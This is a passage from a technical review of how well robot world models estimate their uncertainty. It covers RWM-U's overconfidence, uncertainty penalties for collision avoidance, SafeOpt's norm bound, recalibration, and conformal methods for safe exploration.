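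In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) tested the uncertainty estimate of RWM-U, the model Li and colleagues used for their walking robots. Singh used the released model and the ten recorded episodes of ANYmal D that came with it, which give 20 separate trajectories. Over 100 steps, the disagreement among the model's five heads had a rank correlation of 0.90 with its error.

Some of this correlation is easy to achieve, because errors grow during an imagined attempt and even the step number would correlate with them. But disagreement ranked the errors better than the step number did at every horizon of eight steps or more. When Singh compared only points from the same attempt and the same depth, the correlation was still 0.42, so disagreement carries information beyond attempt and depth.

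Disagreement was less useful for deciding when to correct the model. Singh corrected the model a limited number of times, each time resetting its predicted state to the true one. Correcting it when disagreement was high left more error after 368 steps than correcting it the same number of times at regular intervals.

### Are the errors as large as the uncertainty implies?

If errors follow a normal distribution and the uncertainty has the right size, 68% of outcomes fall within one standard deviation of the prediction. Singh found that only 16% did for the released RWM-U model after one step, and 4.6% over 100 steps. To reach 68%, the disagreement would have to be 6.6 times as large after one step, 31 times as large over 100 steps and 42 times as large over 368 steps.

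The shortfall after one step can't come from accumulated error. Part of it probably comes from the recurrent network, or *trunk*, that all five heads share, since disagreement between heads doesn't reveal a mistake they all make. Each head shares 89% of its parameters with the others.

Singh trained five fully separate networks to see how much the trunk matters. Over 100 steps, this halved the ratio of error to disagreement, but the separate networks were still overconfident. They had 3.5 times as many parameters, which may explain part of the gain. The test had only four trajectories.

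The shortfall grows with the horizon because of how the released evaluation code makes long predictions. After every step, it averages the five heads' predictions and gives every head that average as its next input. Even at step 100, all the heads start from the same state, so their predictions differ only by what that one step adds, while the error has been accumulating since the start.

Singh then let each head continue from its own predictions, so the five imagined paths could spread out. Coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%, which is still about half of what it should be. Singh did not test the version in the released code for training policies, where one head predicts for each imagined robot.

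RWM-U's heads also predict their own noise, and this estimate is useless. In training, the code draws a random sample from a head's prediction and penalises its squared distance from the true value y. For a prediction with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average penalty is

(μ − y)² + σ²

which is smallest when σ is zero, however noisy the robot is. In the released model, σ was 1,827 times smaller than the one-step error. This doesn't affect RWM-U's penalty, which uses only the disagreement. It would ruin a measure like UPSi's g, the share of the total variance that comes from noise, because g would be close to zero everywhere. Singh inspected 13 public code bases and found this type of noise estimate in ten of them. Only one can train it this way, so the fault seems to be rare.

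### Can a larger λ make up for it?

Li and colleagues never claimed that their uncertainty estimates had the right magnitude, and a penalty doesn't necessarily need them to. If u is 6.6 times too small at every step, multiplying λ by 6.6 exactly corrects the penalty.

This no longer works when the factor grows during the attempt. Suppose two policies each make the robot stray one unit from its predicted path, one early in the attempt and the other late. If the disagreement is 6.6 times too small early and 31 times too small late, u is 0.15 for the first policy and 0.032 for the second. With λ = 6.6, the penalties are 1 and 0.21, so the search favours the policy whose errors come late. With λ = 31, the penalties are 4.7 and 1, and the larger one may be enough to make the robot stand still.

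MOPO's theory doesn't require u to match the error accumulated since the start, because its bound adds up one-step errors, each measured from the state the model has already reached. Singh accepts this and treats the one-step shortfall as the fairer test of the penalty. This argument doesn't cover methods that use u to judge how far the robot may have strayed, for instance to keep it clear of a wall.

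Li and colleagues' paper defines u as the variance of the five means, but their code uses the standard deviation, which the first author confirmed is what they intended. When the standard deviation is 0.1, the variance is 0.01, so an engineer who followed the paper with λ = 1 would apply a penalty one-tenth as large.

These measurements cover 200 seconds of simulated data from one robot using one gait on flat ground. Nobody recorded which data trained the released model. If it trained on these episodes, its true overconfidence over long horizons is probably worse than measured. Singh trained no policies in this audit, so it doesn't show how errors in the size of the model's uncertainty affect a trained policy. On the physical robots, λ = 1 still produced a stable walk.

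In a later audit, Singh trained policies in models with five heads and tested them in a hand-built physics simulator. With a model trained on the ten recorded episodes, one policy stood still and another fell in every episode. Penalizing disagreement among the heads did not make up for the absence of falls in the data.

The heads of another model, trained on 6 million simulated transitions, disagreed more than those of the released model. The same kind of penalty outweighed any reward for walking, so the policy learned to end its imagined attempts after a single step. Singh traced part of this failure to mistakes in how the model was trained. Still, a λ that works with one model can fail badly with another.

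### Is uncertainty high where the robot may be harmed?

In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang tested whether an uncertainty penalty keeps a simulated robot from hitting things. The robot had to cross a square arena, 10 metres on each side, with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. It sensed its surroundings with 32 laser beams but could not directly observe how the obstacles were moving. At each step, a planner compared 50 sequences of ten actions and chose the one with the lowest cost:

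cost = distance to the goal + λ × risk

Wang kept the model and the planner fixed and tried four definitions of risk. One was the model's uncertainty about the next states, and two others were based on the distance to the nearest obstacle and the time until a collision. The fourth was a small network's prediction of collisions, which it had learned from past episodes. The table shows how many of 200 episodes ended in a collision:

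| Definition of risk | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Learned collision risk | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Distance to the nearest obstacle | 26% | 4% | 1% |

Collisions rose from 52 (26%) to 68 (34%). If the episodes were independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 8% of the time (z = 1.75), so the rise is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The 95% confidence interval for the change in collision rate runs from a decrease of about 1 percentage point to an increase of about 17.

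However, Wang used the same 200 starting positions, goals and obstacle layouts for every setting, which makes the comparison more sensitive. The rise in collisions would be significant at the 5% level if the outcome changed in fewer than about 60 of the 200 layouts, but the paper doesn't report how many changed. Its paired test compares the uncertainty penalty with the learned collision risk at λ = 5, where the difference is far too large to be due to chance. The results are therefore suggestive evidence that the uncertainty penalty caused collisions, and much stronger evidence that it did little to prevent them.

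To explain the failure, Wang compared the model's uncertainty with the robot's true distance from obstacles in about 50,000 states. The correlation between uncertainty and closeness to an obstacle was 0.11 overall, 0.21 for fixed obstacles and −0.06 for moving ones, so the model was slightly more certain when the robot was closer to a moving obstacle. Once the robot had seen an obstacle, the model could predict what would happen around it. The model was least certain in open areas with little data, so the penalty pushed the robot from open space into narrow gaps.

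Wang checked the predicted error sizes for all four types of model in the study and found them well calibrated, so better calibration would not have solved this problem. An estimate can be right about the size of a model's errors and still not show where the obstacles are.

The alternatives had advantages that a real robot might lack. The distance measure used the obstacles' current positions from the simulator's map, and a collision is by definition a distance that is too small. The learned predictor needed recorded collisions, which are expensive to collect on hardware. It is unclear which model Wang used for the comparison, since none of the four had a collision rate of 26% in the study's main results.

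Wang limits the conclusion to cases where the robot can't observe everything relevant and a small change in movement can turn a near miss into a crash. Uncertainty penalties should work better when the robot observes its full state and its dynamics are smooth. The experiments used laser sensing rather than cameras and did not involve a physical robot.

Kahn and colleagues' speed rule and SEVI's recovery trigger both reduced proxies for damage on physical robots. Both measured uncertainty about the harmful event rather than about the next state.

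Wang recommends checking any such signal against recorded outcomes before using it, and rejecting it if its correlation with harm is below 0.3. Model uncertainty would have failed that check here. The check requires examples of harm, but a few staged low-speed collisions might be enough for a first test.

### How a wrong constant undoes SafeOpt's guarantee

The size of the uncertainty matters directly in SafeOpt, which runs a controller setting if its predicted safety margin minus β standard deviations is at least zero. The earlier estimate of a 2.3% risk at β = 2 assumed that the Gaussian process was correct. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, examined what happens without that assumption. For a fixed but unknown function, a valid choice is

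β = B + (R/s)√(ln det(I + K/s²) + 2 ln(1/δ))

δ is the accepted chance that the true function leaves the predicted band anywhere, at any time during the search. R is a bound on the measurement noise, s² is the noise variance that the Gaussian process assumes, and K contains the similarities between the settings already tried.

The difficult part is B, which must be at least as large as the function's *norm*, a measure of how high its peaks are and how sharply it changes. With a standard similarity function, a single smooth bump 3 units high has a norm of 3, and sharper rises and falls in the same space increase the norm.

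The guarantee holds only if B is large enough. Suppose the second term in the formula is 4, and a setting has a predicted margin of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the true norm is 10, β should be 14, and the cautious estimate is −0.2, so SafeOpt rejects the setting. If an engineer assumes B = 2.5, β falls to 6.5 and the estimate rises to 0.175, so the robot runs the setting, and the engineer cannot tell from the calculation that B is too small.

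Fiedler and colleagues measured the effect on an artificial function with a norm of 10. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times with each choice of β, and set δ to 0.01 in the runs that used the formula:

| Choice of β | Runs that tried an unsafe setting |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Formula with B = 2.5 | 1,338 |
| Formula with the true norm | 0 |

With δ = 0.01, at most about 100 runs should have been unsafe. These rates apply to one artificial function and don't predict how often a robot would crash. But a fixed β of 2, 3 or 4 is common in practice, and Fiedler and colleagues knew of no earlier implementation of SafeOpt that used a valid bound. Successful robot trials show that a fixed β can work well, but without the theoretical guarantee.

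Choosing a very large B isn't a good solution either, because the search may then find no new setting it considers safe. Engineers also have no established way to work out the norm from what they know about a robot. Fiedler and colleagues therefore removed it from the safety check. Their algorithm, LoSBO, treats a new setting as safe if

y − E − L × distance ≥ h

where y is a result already measured at a nearby setting, E is the largest possible measurement error, L is the fastest rate at which the result can change, and h is the lowest safe value. If the robot cleared an obstacle by 0.5 m, E is 0.05 m, L is 0.3 m per unit and h is 0, every setting within 1.5 units is safe. The Gaussian process still suggests what to try next, but its errors can no longer make the robot try an unsafe setting.

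The new constants are easier to understand, and an engineer may be able to get L from physics or a detailed simulation. They can still be wrong, especially for a walking robot whose performance drops suddenly, because measuring that drop requires making the robot fall.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) estimates the norm from data instead. Its algorithm generates many random functions that fit the measurements so far and chooses a B near the top of the range of their norms. With 130 random functions, the paper's theorem gives 99% confidence that B is large enough with a probability of at least 95%. The theorem assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the random functions' norms, and nobody can check this assumption for a new robot. Tokmak and colleagues used the method safely on a physical inverted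 pendulum.

Noise can also make the bound fail. In an artificial test in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025), standard methods tried unsafe settings when a few measurements had very large errors. A version designed for such noise stayed safe and then tuned a physical Franka arm's controller without violations, but it still assumed a norm of 1. According to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), SafeOpt's bounds still depend on a known or estimated norm and on the right similarity function.

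### Recalibration

The simplest way to correct uncertainty that is too large or too small is to multiply it by a factor. Because RWM-U underestimates uncertainty more at longer horizons, Singh fitted a separate factor for each horizon on nine episodes and tested it on the tenth. This brought the share of outcomes within one standard deviation to within ten percentage points of 68% at every horizon.

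Large errors remained too common. Over 100 steps, 84% of outcomes fell within two standard deviations, compared with the 95% expected of a normal distribution. These rare large errors are the most likely cause of a robot's fall, so a correction that works for typical errors may not prevent much damage.

The evidence was weaker for episodes the model had never seen. With Singh's own models, coverage over 100 steps averaged 67%, which is almost exactly right, but the models were calibrated in only 72 of 180 separate checks on individual episodes and horizons. They overestimated uncertainty on some episodes and underestimated it on others, and these errors cancelled out in the average. Recalibration also can't change the ranking within a horizon, so it wouldn't fix a case like policy C, whose uncertainty was under-reported.

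### Conformal thresholds

*Conformal prediction* sets a threshold by counting past errors, without assuming that they follow a normal distribution:

1. Keep n attempts out of training and give each one a score, such as the largest distance between the predicted and actual paths.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Use the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. The score of a new attempt is at or below it with a probability of at least 1 − α.

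This works if the attempts are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. The new score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking. For α = 0.1, nine attempts are enough, and the threshold is the highest of the nine scores. For α = 0.01, 99 attempts are needed. The steps within one attempt don't count as separate attempts, because each depends on the one before.

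*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) uses such a threshold as a safety margin. If the threshold is 0.2 m, the planner keeps the predicted path at least 0.2 m further from every obstacle. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) applies one to the predicted probability that a robot will spill a bottle, and a backup controller takes over when the probability exceeds it. This avoids the problem in Wang's study because the threshold applies to the predicted probability of the harm itself.

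*Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) points out that a margin of the same size everywhere can't guide a robot towards places where the model is more accurate. Its method uses camera images to adjust the margin to the surroundings.

*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) also calibrates a certainty constraint. It draws an ellipsoid around the model's representations of familiar images, just large enough to contain a chosen share of them. As with UNISafe's threshold, representations of unfamiliar images may still fall inside.

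Exchangeability is hard to achieve when a robot is learning. A new policy visits different states from the one that produced the calibration data, and the search tends to choose policies whose errors the model underestimates. A threshold based on the old policy may therefore be too low for the new one. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) adjusts the threshold during operation based on recent errors. This can track gradual changes, but the first large error comes before the adjustment and may break the robot.

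Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, deal with the change of policy directly. They start from a policy π₀ that is known to be safe enough and a new policy π that promises more reward but is untested. Their method mixes the two by limiting how much more often the robot may take any action than π₀ would:

probability of action a ∝ min(π(a), βπ₀(a))

This β is unrelated to the β in SafeOpt. A small value keeps the robot close to the safe policy, and a large one lets it follow the new policy.

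Suppose the safe policy takes a long stride 1% of the time and the new one takes it half the time. With β = 5, the mixture takes it about 9% of the time, and with β = 10 about 17%. The safe policy's 1,000 recorded actions include ten long strides, four of which made the robot stumble. To estimate a mixture's risk of stumbling, the method weights each recorded action by the mixture's probability of taking it divided by the safe policy's. As a precaution, it also adds one imaginary action with the largest weight and the worst outcome. The estimated risk is then 4.5% for β = 5 and 8.2% for β = 10. If the engineer accepts a 5% risk, the robot can use β = 5 but not β = 10.

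The method increases β gradually and stops before the estimated risk exceeds the accepted level α. Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is then at most

α + max(α, M − α)ε

where M is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen β could change if one calibration example were different. The method needs no dynamics model and no estimate of epistemic uncertainty, because it measures harm in the recorded data. It does make several assumptions:

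- The safe policy's risk is at most α.
- The probability of every action under both policies is known, and each policy sometimes takes every action that the other might take.
- The situations in which the robot has to act don't change.
- The loss has a known maximum.

The third assumption is a problem for walking robots, because each action changes the state in which the robot chooses the next one. An engineer could treat a whole attempt as a single action, but then the ratios between the two policies' action probabilities multiply. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to take each of 100 actions, it is nearly 14,000 times as likely to produce the whole sequence. A small log can't give a useful estimate of risk with ratios that large. The method also doesn't work with controllers that always take the same action in a given state, as many in policy search do, unless someone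 adds randomness to them.

The proof also assumes exact weights, while the practical version approximates them. Prinster and colleagues tested the method on selecting training data and designing molecular sequences. In the sequence task, more than 80% of the designs soon broke the rules without the method. Moderate limits on risk also slightly improved the final results. One of the data-selection tasks used measurements from a robot arm, but no robot moved in any of the experiments. The guarantee is an average over situations, so a robot could meet a 5% limit on falls overall and still fall every time it reaches a particular staircase.
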